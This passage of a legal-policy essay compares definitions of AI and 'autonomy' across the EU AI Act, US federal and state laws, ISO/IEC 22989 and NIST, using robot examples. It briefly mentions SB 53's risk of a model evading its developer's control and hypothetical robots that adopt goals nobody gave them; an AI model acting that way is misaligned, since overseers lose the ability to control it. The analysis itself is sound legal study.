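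The chess example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, where the Commission lists search and optimisation methods among the techniques that make a system AI. The July 2026 amendments are another reason to read the exclusion narrowly. They add an annex of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and one code covers AI systems "based on search and optimisation". The codes do not define AI, but lawmakers would have had little reason to create this one if the Act excluded all such software.

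The exclusion that mentions linear and logistic regression may have the largest practical effect. Logistic regression can estimate the probability that a person will fail to repay a loan from facts such as income and missed payments. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) warns that lenders and insurers commonly use the excluded methods for credit scoring and underwriting. Many systems that would otherwise be high-risk could therefore fall outside the Act.

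The Commission seems to exclude regression models themselves, as well as tools that make regression faster. Its exclusion of systems that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression" could cover only the tools, but the Commission then says that "those models" can infer and still do not go beyond basic data processing.

Linklaters suggests that the unclear definition may not matter much in practice, because the strictly regulated uses will often need technology sophisticated enough to count as AI under any interpretation. That is plausible for facial recognition but less so for credit scoring, which is also a high-risk use and which a lender can do with an old and simple technique.

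A lender that relies on the exclusion takes a risk because the guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. Data Protection Report cautions that courts and market surveillance authorities might not follow the guidelines. The Commission also rules out any automatic determination or exhaustive list, and says each system needs its own assessment.

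### How autonomy affects classification

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls in an area the list already contains, such as employment or education, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. The criteria for judging that risk include how autonomous the system is, whether a person can override it, how widely people use it, and how easily they can correct or reverse its results. High autonomy alone is therefore not enough, and a tool with little autonomy could still qualify if people found its effects hard to undo.

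Article 6(3) works in the opposite direction. It exempts some systems even though their use is on the list, if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

- narrow procedural tasks
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
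- preparing for an assessment

A system's influence on a decision is different from its independence from people. A program that sorts incoming job applications into folders can qualify for the exemption even if it runs unsupervised, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that scores the applicants does not qualify, even if a recruiter checks every score, because it profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, and the Act never exempts a listed system that does this.

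A company that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The 2026 amendments simplified the registration but kept both duties.

The amendments also clarify when an AI system in a regulated product is a safety component, which can make it high-risk. A system does not count as a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation, convenience or quality control. It does count if its failure would endanger health or safety. Replacing a person is therefore not enough to make a component high-risk.

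Autonomy is also one of the factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether to place a general-purpose model in the Act's stricter tier. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this tier if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can add other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations includes autonomy, along with the model's ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use.

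Unlike Article 7, this criterion does not mention a person's ability to override the system. That makes sense because the same model may end up in a chatbot whose answers a person reads or in software that acts unsupervised. Before anyone has built those products, an evaluator can only assess how much the model can do alone. "Autonomy" here still concerns independence, but as a capability of the model rather than a fact about how people use it.

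### Matching oversight to autonomy

Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's autonomy. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the customer to carry out, such as having a trained employee review the system's results. The Commission calls autonomy "an important consideration" in designing these measures in its guidelines on the definition.

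The rule becomes circular if a system's autonomy is measured with its safeguards in place. Suppose a company has an employee approve every recommendation from a hiring tool. The tool now operates less independently, which would seem to justify less oversight. The company could then remove the employee, which would make the tool more autonomous again. To avoid this, the provider has to judge how autonomous the system would be without safeguards, and then decide which safeguards the system needs.

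The Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that compares faces in a crowd with a database, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The system remains high-risk despite these checks, just as human review does not take a system out of the Act's definition of an AI system.

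Companies still have little technical guidance on measuring autonomy for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk AI. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

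### What applies in December 2026

The provisions that use autonomy take effect at different times. The dates below come from the official text of the 2026 amendments and the Parliament's timeline.

| Provision | What autonomy does there | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | Helps define an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Annex XIII | Helps classify general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
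| Articles 7 and 14, for listed uses such as hiring | Helps decide which uses to add and how much oversight they need | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Helps decide how much oversight is needed | 2 August 2028 |

Article 6(3), which concerns influence on decisions, takes effect on the same date as the other rules for listed uses. The definition already matters for the Act's bans and its rule on staff AI literacy, which have applied since February 2025. Most transparency duties followed in August 2026. On 2 December 2026, new bans took effect on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company that sells a hiring tool still has almost a year before it must meet the oversight requirements.

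The amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Union, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

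The amendments did not change the definition of an AI system, but they did make part of the European Commission's guidelines out of date. A footnote in the guidelines still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for exempting older systems. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission promised to update the guidelines as practical experience and new questions arose.

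## United States laws test for unpredictable conditions, for missing oversight or for neither

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's and no single definition of the systems its rules cover. Congress has written two influential definitions, federal agencies use both, and the states have added their own. Only one of the two federal definitions includes a test that resembles autonomy, although it does not use the word.

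### Section 238(g) and its alternatives

The older definition, section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, took effect in August 2018 as part of the defence legislation for the 2019 fiscal year. It starts with artificial systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", which is the unpredictable-conditions meaning of autonomy.

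A system can fail this test and still be AI, because the sentence continues with "or". Its second half covers systems that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Congress then listed four more alternatives:

- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks
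- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting

A system needs to match only one item, so Stanford Law School treats the section as five definitions. Working unsupervised in unpredictable conditions is therefore enough to qualify a system as AI, but it isn't required. If a radiologist checks every scan, a tumour detector fails the oversight test but still qualifies because its developers used machine learning. The list may also be incomplete, because Congress wrote that AI "includes" these items, whereas the EU's definition uses "means".

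The first half of the first sentence requires a system to perform tasks without significant oversight, while the second half requires only the ability to learn. The oversight test therefore depends on how people use the system. The same delivery robot could pass it in a city where nobody supervises it and fail in another where an operator watches every trip.

### Why test for unpredictable conditions

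Two safeguards usually stop a machine from doing harm: its designers anticipate the conditions it will meet, or somebody watches it and can step in. A lift runs all day without an operator, but its designers know nearly everything about the shaft. A remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot enters places its designers could not foresee, but a technician guides it. A delivery robot alone in a crowded square may have neither safeguard.

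The best argument for the test is that it identifies systems that lack both predictable conditions and human oversight. It names no technique, so it would not become outdated if engineers stopped using neural networks. It also excludes a payroll program that merely runs unattended, which would count as autonomous if autonomy meant only independence.

Section 238(g) sets no threshold for "unpredictable" or "significant". Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an analysis for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, asks what would count as significant human oversight. One employee might watch a single delivery robot or forty at once. The employee might be able to stop a robot but see only what its camera shows. The section doesn't specify whether either arrangement is enough, and according to Dalton, courts have done little to interpret it.

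It is also unclear who must find the circumstances unpredictable. Nobody knows when a particular pedestrian will step in front of the robot, but its designers know that pedestrians do this. After running robots in the square for two years, a company could probably predict most of what happens there. It could then argue that the circumstances are no longer unpredictable, even though neither the robot nor the square has changed.

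This vagueness rarely affects whether a system counts as AI because, as Dalton points out, most current AI systems qualify in several ways. The delivery robot perceives, plans and moves, so it is AI under section 238(g) even with an attentive supervisor.

The test matters by itself only for a system that copes unsupervised with unpredictable conditions but does not learn, plan or do anything else on the list. A flood barrier that closes itself according to handwritten rules about water level and wind comes close, but few people would call it AI. The test describes well where danger can lie, but it adds little to the definition except machinery of this kind.

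### From a defence provision to government-wide guidance

Congress wrote the definition of AI in section 238(g) only for the purposes of section 238, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Section 238 also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019, and the report noted that the government had no official definition at the time.

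Dalton explains that the definition helped the Department of Defense to coordinate its AI work, put a senior official in charge of it and justify spending. A broad definition suits those purposes because the official's authority should not depend on which technique a project uses. Even then, contractors can exploit the breadth by labeling ordinary software as AI to attract funding. Dalton sees a problem in the definition's spread to regulation because regulation needs more precision.

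The definition in section 238(g) spread partly by cross-reference. The AI in Government Act of 2020 refers to it, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted it for its rules on how agencies use AI. In its response to public comments, OMB (2024) said it did so to be consistent with that act. One commenter had called the definition too narrow and inconsistent with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the other federal definition. Others wanted OMB to mention automated decision-making systems explicitly.

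The Trump administration replaced Biden's rules in April 2025 but kept the definition, as Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) explain in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*. The new memorandum on agency use, M-25-21, carries out an executive order that uses the other federal definition, so the two documents define AI differently, as their predecessors did.

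### How the budget office interprets it

In the 2025 memorandum, OMB tells agencies that the definition includes systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous", with or without human oversight. OMB used the same sentence under the previous administration, in its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024). For the 2025 inventories, due that December, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) again referred agencies to section 238(g) and this interpretation.

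Agencies therefore have to treat autonomy as a description of a system rather than a requirement. This fits the statute, because a system with no autonomy can still qualify under one of the other alternatives. OMB's interpretation also means that an agency cannot leave a system out of its inventory just because an employee approves each result.

OMB also excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which is harder to reconcile with the statute. These include robotic process automation, software that repeats office routines such as copying data from one form to another. The flood barrier would also be excluded, even if it worked unsupervised through unpredictable storms. OMB thus excludes nearly all the systems that would qualify only under the statute's first test.

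The result resembles the EU's, where a similar exclusion of human-defined rules largely determines which systems count as AI. But OMB also says that no system is too simple to count, whatever its type of model, number of parameters or amount of training data. A logistic regression model for credit scoring would probably be AI for a federal agency, whereas the European Commission appears to exclude it.

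Counting as AI creates few duties by itself. An agency normally has to list the use in its annual inventory, and it can report common uses together, such as sorting incoming email or scheduling internal meetings. The Department of Defense, for which Congress wrote the definition, is exempt from the inventory.

The heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency can classify AI as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". For example, OMB presumes that a tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for detecting fraud in government services, even if a caseworker makes the final decision.

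If a use is high-impact, however, the agency must provide suitable human oversight. OMB makes an allowance for safety mechanisms that must act immediately, since waiting for a person's approval would defeat their purpose, but the agency must still decide what other oversight is appropriate. This is sensible for a system like an airbag, which nobody can supervise during a crash, because people can still test it beforehand and investigate its failures.

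### The 2020 definition has no autonomy test

The second federal definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (U.S. Code, 2024), comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that can influence real or virtual environments by making predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

The definition then describes three steps. The system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive its environment, turns those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and uses the models to formulate options for information or action. The word "automated" applies only to the analysis, so a system can meet the definition even if a person chooses the inputs, supervises the system and decides what to do with the options.

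Congress took most of the opening words of its AI definition from the OECD's 2019 definition but left out the sentence about "varying levels of autonomy". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, says that Congress wanted a unified federal definition and aligned it closely with the OECD's. If the drafters had thought the autonomy sentence limited the OECD's definition, removing it would have made the American one broader and less closely aligned. The omission makes more sense if they thought the sentence described AI systems without setting a requirement, though they may just have wanted a shorter text.

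A lawyer could argue that the words "human-defined objectives" in the federal definition exclude a system that sets its own goals. Greater autonomy, in the sense of changing goals, would then take a system outside the law. The OECD's 2023 wording avoids this problem. Under the federal wording, the best answer is probably the OECD's argument that a system's objectives always trace back to a person, though this is less convincing the more remote the connection between the person's instructions and the system's goals.

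OMB's rules and the agency inventories now follow the definition in section 238(g), and the Federal Highway Administration's *AI Definitions & Concepts* repeats its wording for transport professionals. Adams and colleagues find that many executive orders under both Biden and Trump use the 2020 definition, while many proposed federal laws use the 2020 definition, section 238(g)'s or both.

OMB's memorandum also uses the Advancing American AI Act's definition of "AI system", which does not mention autonomy. The definition covers software using "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms or other forms of artificial intelligence", so a system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

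In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

### State definitions

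The states mostly follow the OECD, but they disagree about whether to keep its reference to autonomy.

| State law | What it covers | Role of autonomy or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| California's general definition (AB 2885), repeated in SB 53 and AB 316 | Systems that infer from input how to generate outputs | Descriptor |
| Texas's 2025 AI law | Systems that infer from input how to generate outputs | None |
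| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, now replaced | Systems that infer from input how to generate outputs | None |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Technology that processes personal data and generates output used in decisions about people | No general test |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Systems that match the federal 2020 definition | None |
| Utah's generative AI law | Systems trained on data that converse with people and produce unscripted, human-like output | Necessary condition: limited or no human oversight |

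California defines AI as a machine-based or engineered system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer how to generate outputs. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee quotes this wording from the government code, and its Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes it from a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data.

Unlike the OECD, California put the phrase about autonomy in the same sentence as the ability to infer and joined the two with "and". Read literally, the definition would cover only a system whose own autonomy varies, which is the misreading the OECD had tried to prevent. Reading the phrase as a description rather than a requirement makes more sense, since nothing suggests that legislators wanted this result and the text sets no minimum level of autonomy.

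Texas's law and Colorado's 2024 act avoid the problem by leaving autonomy out of otherwise similar definitions. The Texas definition should cover the same systems as California's, unless a California court reads California's definition literally.

Colorado has since abandoned its definition of AI. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates automated decision-making technology that materially influences important decisions, such as hiring or lending. It has no autonomy test, though some exclusions depend on human involvement, including one for spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not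 use machine learning.

The original text of New York's RAISE Act followed the 2020 federal definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's SB 53. If New York adopts California's phrase about autonomy, and the phrase is only descriptive, the act should still cover much the same systems.

Utah's definition of generative AI is the only one in the table that makes limited or absent oversight a condition. A business can therefore avoid the definition by having an employee properly review each reply before a customer receives it. That suits the law's purpose, which is to make businesses disclose in certain situations that a customer is dealing with AI, because a customer is less likely to be misled by replies that an employee has read and approved. The same option might be a serious loophole in a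 law about dangerous systems. Utah does not specify how much oversight is "limited", so a business that checks one reply in ten cannot be sure whether the definition applies.

### Missing oversight as part of a harm

SB 53 has a second reference to human involvement, and this one limits what the law covers. The law concerns frontier models, the large general-purpose models at the leading edge of AI. It requires their biggest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

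- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 requires a lack of human oversight only for the item on cyberattacks and crimes. The risk of a terrorist using a model to design a biological weapon therefore counts even if a person directs every step. But if criminals closely supervise a model while it attacks a power grid, the attack does not appear to count, however much damage it causes.

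The distinction between cyberattacks that people direct and those a model carries out without meaningful supervision is easier to defend as a way of assigning blame than as a way of predicting damage. The criminal law can punish people who direct an attack, and their involvement makes the model look more like a tool. In the second case, there may be nobody who intended the particular harm, so the developer's precautions matter more. But the victims of a power cut suffer the same harm either way, and the prospect of prosecution may not deter attackers in another country.

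New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, similarly defines a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model causes or materially enables. The harm must come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Because the second test asks whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it, it doesn't depend on whether a model can intend anything.

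New York's 2025 test and California's could give different results if an employee watches a model move money between accounts and does nothing as it begins to steal. The conduct could meet New York's test because there is no human intervention. In California, a company could argue that the law does not cover the theft because the employee was overseeing the model. A prosecutor could reply that watching a theft without trying to stop it is not meaningful oversight. Neither state provides a measure of "meaningful", which leaves the same uncertainty as "significant" in section 238(g).

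The uncertainty matters more under SB 53 than under section 238(g), because a supervised cyberattack has no obvious other way to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A system that fails the oversight test in section 238(g) usually qualifies as AI in another way. However, SB 53's high thresholds for deaths and damage limit the number of disputes, since an unsupervised system such as a spam filter can operate without coming near them.

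### Autonomy is no defence in California

California's AB 316, a 2025 law in force since 1 January 2026, deals with responsibility after a harm has occurred. The law firm Baker Botts describes it as a response to AI developers who had tried to argue that the system, rather than the company, caused the harm. According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill's author wanted to ensure accountability when AI causes harm.

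In civil cases, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". "Autonomously" appears to have the independence meaning here, because the barred defense depends on the AI being a separate actor.

Defendants can still present other defences under AB 316, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, so they are not automatically liable. Suppose a delivery robot takes an unexpected shortcut through a building site and injures a worker. Its operator cannot argue that the robot is to blame because it chose the route itself, but can argue that the injury had another cause or that a careful company would not have foreseen the shortcut.

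The permitted argument about foreseeability may rest on much the same facts as the forbidden defence that the system acted independently. A system's independence is often the reason its behaviour was hard to foresee, so a defendant could describe that independence in detail without calling it a defence. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because it stops the defendant from shifting responsibility to a machine but leaves open whether the defendant took enough care.

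The injured worker could use the same evidence against the operator. If the operator knew that it could not predict the robot's routes, it may have been careless to send the robot out near a building site without supervision. California's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, would then govern the dispute.

AB 316 also shows why courts should not read California's definition of AI literally. The operator might claim that its robot is not AI under the statute because it always works alone, so its level of autonomy never varies. If that argument succeeded, a company could use the autonomy defence only for systems with a constant level of autonomy, including those that never have human supervision. The law would then allow the defence in some of the cases where a company is most likely to blame the machine.

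## ISO, NIST and the question of who sets the goals

The American, European and OECD definitions mostly concern how much a system does without people, and none of them covers whether it can change its own purpose. In the main international vocabulary for AI, "autonomy" is used only for that ability, so a driverless taxi counts as automated but not autonomous.

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published this vocabulary in July 2022 as ISO/IEC 22989. They wrote it for people who draft other standards, and for companies and government agencies that need shared terms. Using it is voluntary.

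### Four entries in the ISO vocabulary

Four entries in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) bear on the question:

- An *AI system* is an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives".
- *Automation* means that a process or system works without human intervention under specified conditions.
- *Autonomy* belongs to a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" while nobody outside it intervenes, controls it or oversees it.
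- *Heteronomy* belongs to a system that operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".

The ISO vocabulary's definition of automation is close to what the OECD and the European Commission call autonomy. A spam filter that sorts mail overnight has some autonomy under the Commission's definition, but ISO would class it as merely automated.

Under the autonomy entry, a system can qualify by modifying either its intended domain of use or its goal. Suppose engineers build a delivery robot for pavements, and it starts using main roads because they are faster. Its goal is still to deliver parcels, but it has changed its domain of use. A robot that strays onto a main road because it misread a map has left its intended domain by mistake and has probably not modified anything.

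As the definitions are worded, a system could be both autonomous and heteronomous, or neither. This is because autonomy is a capability, while heteronomy describes the conditions under which a system is operating. A robot that could change its own goal but has an engineer watching it today is both. The spam filter cannot change its goal, so it isn't autonomous. Whether it is heteronomous depends on whether the choices made by its developers still count as external control when the developers are no longer involved.

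ISO/IEC also added a note to its entry for AI systems, stating that they "are designed to operate with varying levels of automation". The OECD's 2019 sentence was the same except that it ended with "autonomy". The ISO/IEC drafters probably changed the word deliberately, since they knew the OECD's work and had given "autonomy" a different meaning. Keeping the OECD's word would have implied, under their definition, that AI systems are designed to change their own goals to varying extents.

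### NIST cites the standard but uses the other word

Six months later, NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that want to manage the risks of AI. Its definition of an AI system is adapted from both the OECD and ISO/IEC. It defines an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system", where "engineered" matches the ISO text and "machine-based" matches the OECD's. The two texts differ on autonomy, and there NIST followed the OECD in saying that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

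A reader who looks up "autonomy" in the ISO standard will therefore find a meaning that few systems satisfy. This doesn't narrow NIST's definition if the sentence is only a descriptor. But a company that used the ISO entry to grade its products' autonomy for risk management would give a driverless taxi and a spelling checker the same grade, none. NIST almost certainly meant independence from people, as the OECD did.

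Guidance on describing technologies from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government research centre, has a similar mismatch. ORNL's *Autonomy* cites ISO/IEC 22989 for a definition of human-machine teaming, then grades autonomy in six levels, from a script whose outcome a person fully controls to a task the machine does alone. In ISO/IEC 22989's vocabulary, these would be levels of automation.

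The ISO entry requires an autonomous system to operate without human oversight and to be able to change its goal or domain. A payroll program that runs for years without oversight meets only the first condition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) leaves out the second condition when it cites the entry as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. The paper prefers to grade autonomy by capability, from deterministic systems to those that can modify or replicate themselves. But self-modification isn't the same as changing goals, since a program that rewrites its own code to run faster may still be doing the job it was built for.

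NIST also replaced the "human-defined objectives" of the OECD's 2019 text and the ISO standard with "a given set of objectives". Under this wording, the system is still given its objectives, but not necessarily by a person. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its own definition ten months later.

NIST's earlier definition for unmanned systems, such as drones and ground robots, which bidt quotes, describes autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system it communicates with. A drone that receives a search area from its operator, then plans its own route and finds a missing hiker, is highly autonomous under this definition, but under the ISO standard it is autonomous only if it can also decide to look for something else.

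### The case for the strict meaning

The main argument for the goal-changing meaning of "autonomy" is that "automation" already describes a machine that works without people. Using "autonomy" for the same thing leaves no word for a machine that directs itself. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts from the word's literal meaning, self-government. It contrasts a three-level scale from 1990, which allows for an agent that develops its own objectives, with a six-level scale for vehicles, on which "autonomous" is just the highest level of automation. A car at the top of the vehicle scale can drive without supervision even if its passenger chooses every destination.

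The distinction also matters for safety, because engineers test a product for the job and setting they have in mind. If a warehouse robot can decide to guard the building, tests of how safely it moves boxes do little to predict how it will treat a cleaner who arrives at midnight. Such a change of goal or domain can make existing tests irrelevant. More automation doesn't do that by itself, though it does make good testing more important.

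Responsibility is another reason to mark the difference. Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, associates autonomy with a loss of control and a shift of responsibility away from people. This is clearest when a system acquires a goal that nobody gave it, because its owner can truthfully say they never asked for the result. But that doesn't settle who should pay for the harm. Discussing machine learning, bidt points out that the negligence may lie in putting a system on the market without adequate grounds for thinking it dependable. A company that sells a robot able to change its own goals may be negligent in this way.

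The strict meaning also has a practical advantage. It concerns what a system is capable of, so whether the system counts as autonomous shouldn't depend on how many employees are watching it, as it can under section 238(g)'s oversight test.

### Objections to the strict meaning

bidt objects that the ISO definition contradicts several others, which take the goal as given. NIST's work on unmanned systems is one example. Another comes from an expert forum led by acatech, the German academy of engineering, which called a system autonomous only if it can achieve "a predetermined goal" independently, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. NIST's own recent usage still fits this pattern: NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes AI agents as acting autonomously "in service of a specified goal".

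Current scales for grading agents also give little support to the strict meaning of autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they measure how well the agent performs tasks, what role it plays or what role its user plays. The top level of the task performance scale is an agent that can do every task without oversight or control, but such an agent could still be doing only what its owner wants.

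A vocabulary may give an old word a more precise meaning, so ISO/IEC's definition isn't a bad choice just because it differs from others. But the difference does cause confusion, as NIST's framework shows.

bidt also asks how a goal that a system chooses for itself would relate to the reasons people had for building it. Customers buy a warehouse robot to move boxes. They may pay more for one that finds better ways to do so, but few would want it to take up another occupation. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to aim for autonomy in the ISO sense, and where it occurs it is likely to be a fault.

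The most serious objection for a lawmaker is that a law limited to autonomous systems in this sense might cover almost nothing. A spam filter, a tumour detector, a hiring tool and a driverless taxi would all fall outside it, although some of them can do serious harm. The law would also be difficult to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a person approves each decision, but it is much harder to establish that a system could change its goal when it has never done so.

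Like the 2020 federal definition, the ISO entry for AI systems also refers to "human-defined objectives", which could exclude a system that sets its own. A lawyer could answer that the entry for autonomy requires only the ability to set objectives, and that a system is still working for human-defined objectives until it uses that ability, but this answer fails once it does. The OECD's view that every objective traces back to a person would help, but it would make it less clear what counts as the system's own goal.

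These objections are strong when the strict meaning sets a law's scope, but weaker when it defines a prohibition or an extra duty. A law can sensibly forbid something rare, and few violations would mean the law was working. A legislature could regulate hiring tools and driverless taxis by their use, and separately require that no product be able to change its purpose without its maker's approval.

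### New means and new goals

One reply to the objection that no system is autonomous in the ISO sense is that existing systems come close, because they form sub-goals nobody gave them. The OECD acknowledges that some systems do this. If forming a sub-goal counts as modifying a goal, the ISO definition would cover a large share of modern robots and software agents.

The standard's other definitions count against this reply. ISO/IEC use a different word, "planning", for combining actions into a workflow that aims at "a specified goal", and they define an AI agent as an "automated entity" that acts to achieve its goals. An agent can therefore have goals and plan how to reach them without being autonomous. Most sub-goals are steps in such a plan, as when a robot that has to move a box decides to open a door first.

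The warehouse robot shows where the line falls:

| What the robot does | What has changed | Autonomous in the ISO sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes another aisle because a pallet blocks the usual one | The route | No |
| Leaves a box waiting while it recharges | A sub-goal that serves moving boxes | No |
| Stops work and sounds an alarm when it detects smoke, as its designers intended | Which of several built-in goals it pursues | Probably not |
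| Refuses an order to block a fire exit, because of a built-in safety rule | Nothing | No |
| Takes up guarding the building, and carries on when this delays the boxes | The goal itself | Yes |

The alarm is the least certain case. *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (2018) counts choosing among possible goals as part of autonomy, and the robot does switch goals without human input. A literal reading of the ISO entry might cover that. But it would then also cover a vacuum cleaner that switches from cleaning to returning to its dock, which would erase the distinction ISO/IEC wanted to draw between autonomy and automation. It makes more sense to treat the whole list of built-in goals as the goal that people set.

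A system can refuse a user's task, and so appear independent, without forming a new goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) explains that a system may reject a task because it conflicts with goals the developer permanently included. For example, a self-driving car that refuses a passenger's instruction to ignore traffic laws is following the developer's instructions instead.

One way to test a sub-goal is to see whether the system still pursues it when it is no longer useful. Suppose the warehouse robot has one box left to move before it goes out of service, and more than enough charge to move it. If it delivers the box right away, charging was only a means, but if it fully charges its battery first, charging has started to work like a goal in its own right, because the robot delays the job to do it.

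Even then, the robot may not have modified anything. Its training might have rewarded charging so heavily that keeping a full battery was its goal from the start. Its developers would have given it that goal by mistake, and it would never have changed. The ISO entry requires a change, so a mistake made in training would not meet it. A system that keeps learning while in use is more likely to meet it, since its goal could change after release. But many such systems keep optimising the same measure, such as how long people listen to music, and learn only better ways to increase it.

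The distinction between means and goals also depends on how broadly someone states the goal. Guarding the building is a new goal if the robot's job is to move boxes, but it might be a means if the job is to make sure customers receive their orders, because thieves could take the boxes. A company that wanted to avoid a rule on autonomous systems could describe its product's goal so broadly that nothing the product did would count as a change of goal.

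A regulator could reduce this problem by holding companies to the purpose they wrote down before selling the product. Much in the AI Act already depends on a system's intended purpose. A written purpose gives a fairly clear baseline for a robot with one job. It helps less with a general-purpose assistant offered for almost any lawful task, since little falls outside its intended domain.

The word "external" raises a similar difficulty, because whether a system is autonomous can depend on where someone draws its boundary. Suppose a scheduling program switches twenty robots from moving boxes to counting stock. Each robot received its new goal from outside, so none of them is autonomous. But if the scheduler and the robots count as one system, and no person told the scheduler to make the change, the system changed its own goal.

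The sub-goal argument therefore mostly fails, because ordinary planning doesn't make a system autonomous in the ISO sense, and many of the harder cases depend on how people describe the system or its job. But it does show that a law using this meaning would need to specify whose statement of the goal counts and which machines belong to the system.

### How voluntary texts gain legal force

Neither the ISO standard nor the NIST framework is a law, but other rules can give them legal effect. In June 2023, CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged as a European standard. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), lists 34 countries whose standards organisations had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by December 2023. The list includes non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

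That obligation falls on standards organisations, not companies. A robot maker in Germany doesn't break the law by calling its product autonomous when it merely works without a driver. The vocabulary could still affect companies through standards that borrow its terms. DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a German project listing, names JTC 21 as the responsible European committee. JTC 21 is also writing standards for the AI Act.

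If one of those standards used the ISO meaning of autonomy, it could undermine the Act's rule that human oversight must match a system's level of autonomy. Under that meaning, nearly every hiring tool would have no autonomy, even one that rejected applicants with nobody watching. The drafters can avoid this by defining the word in terms of independence from people, as the Act's preamble does. Even if they didn't, a court would have to interpret the Act itself, and a technical vocabulary would not bind the court.

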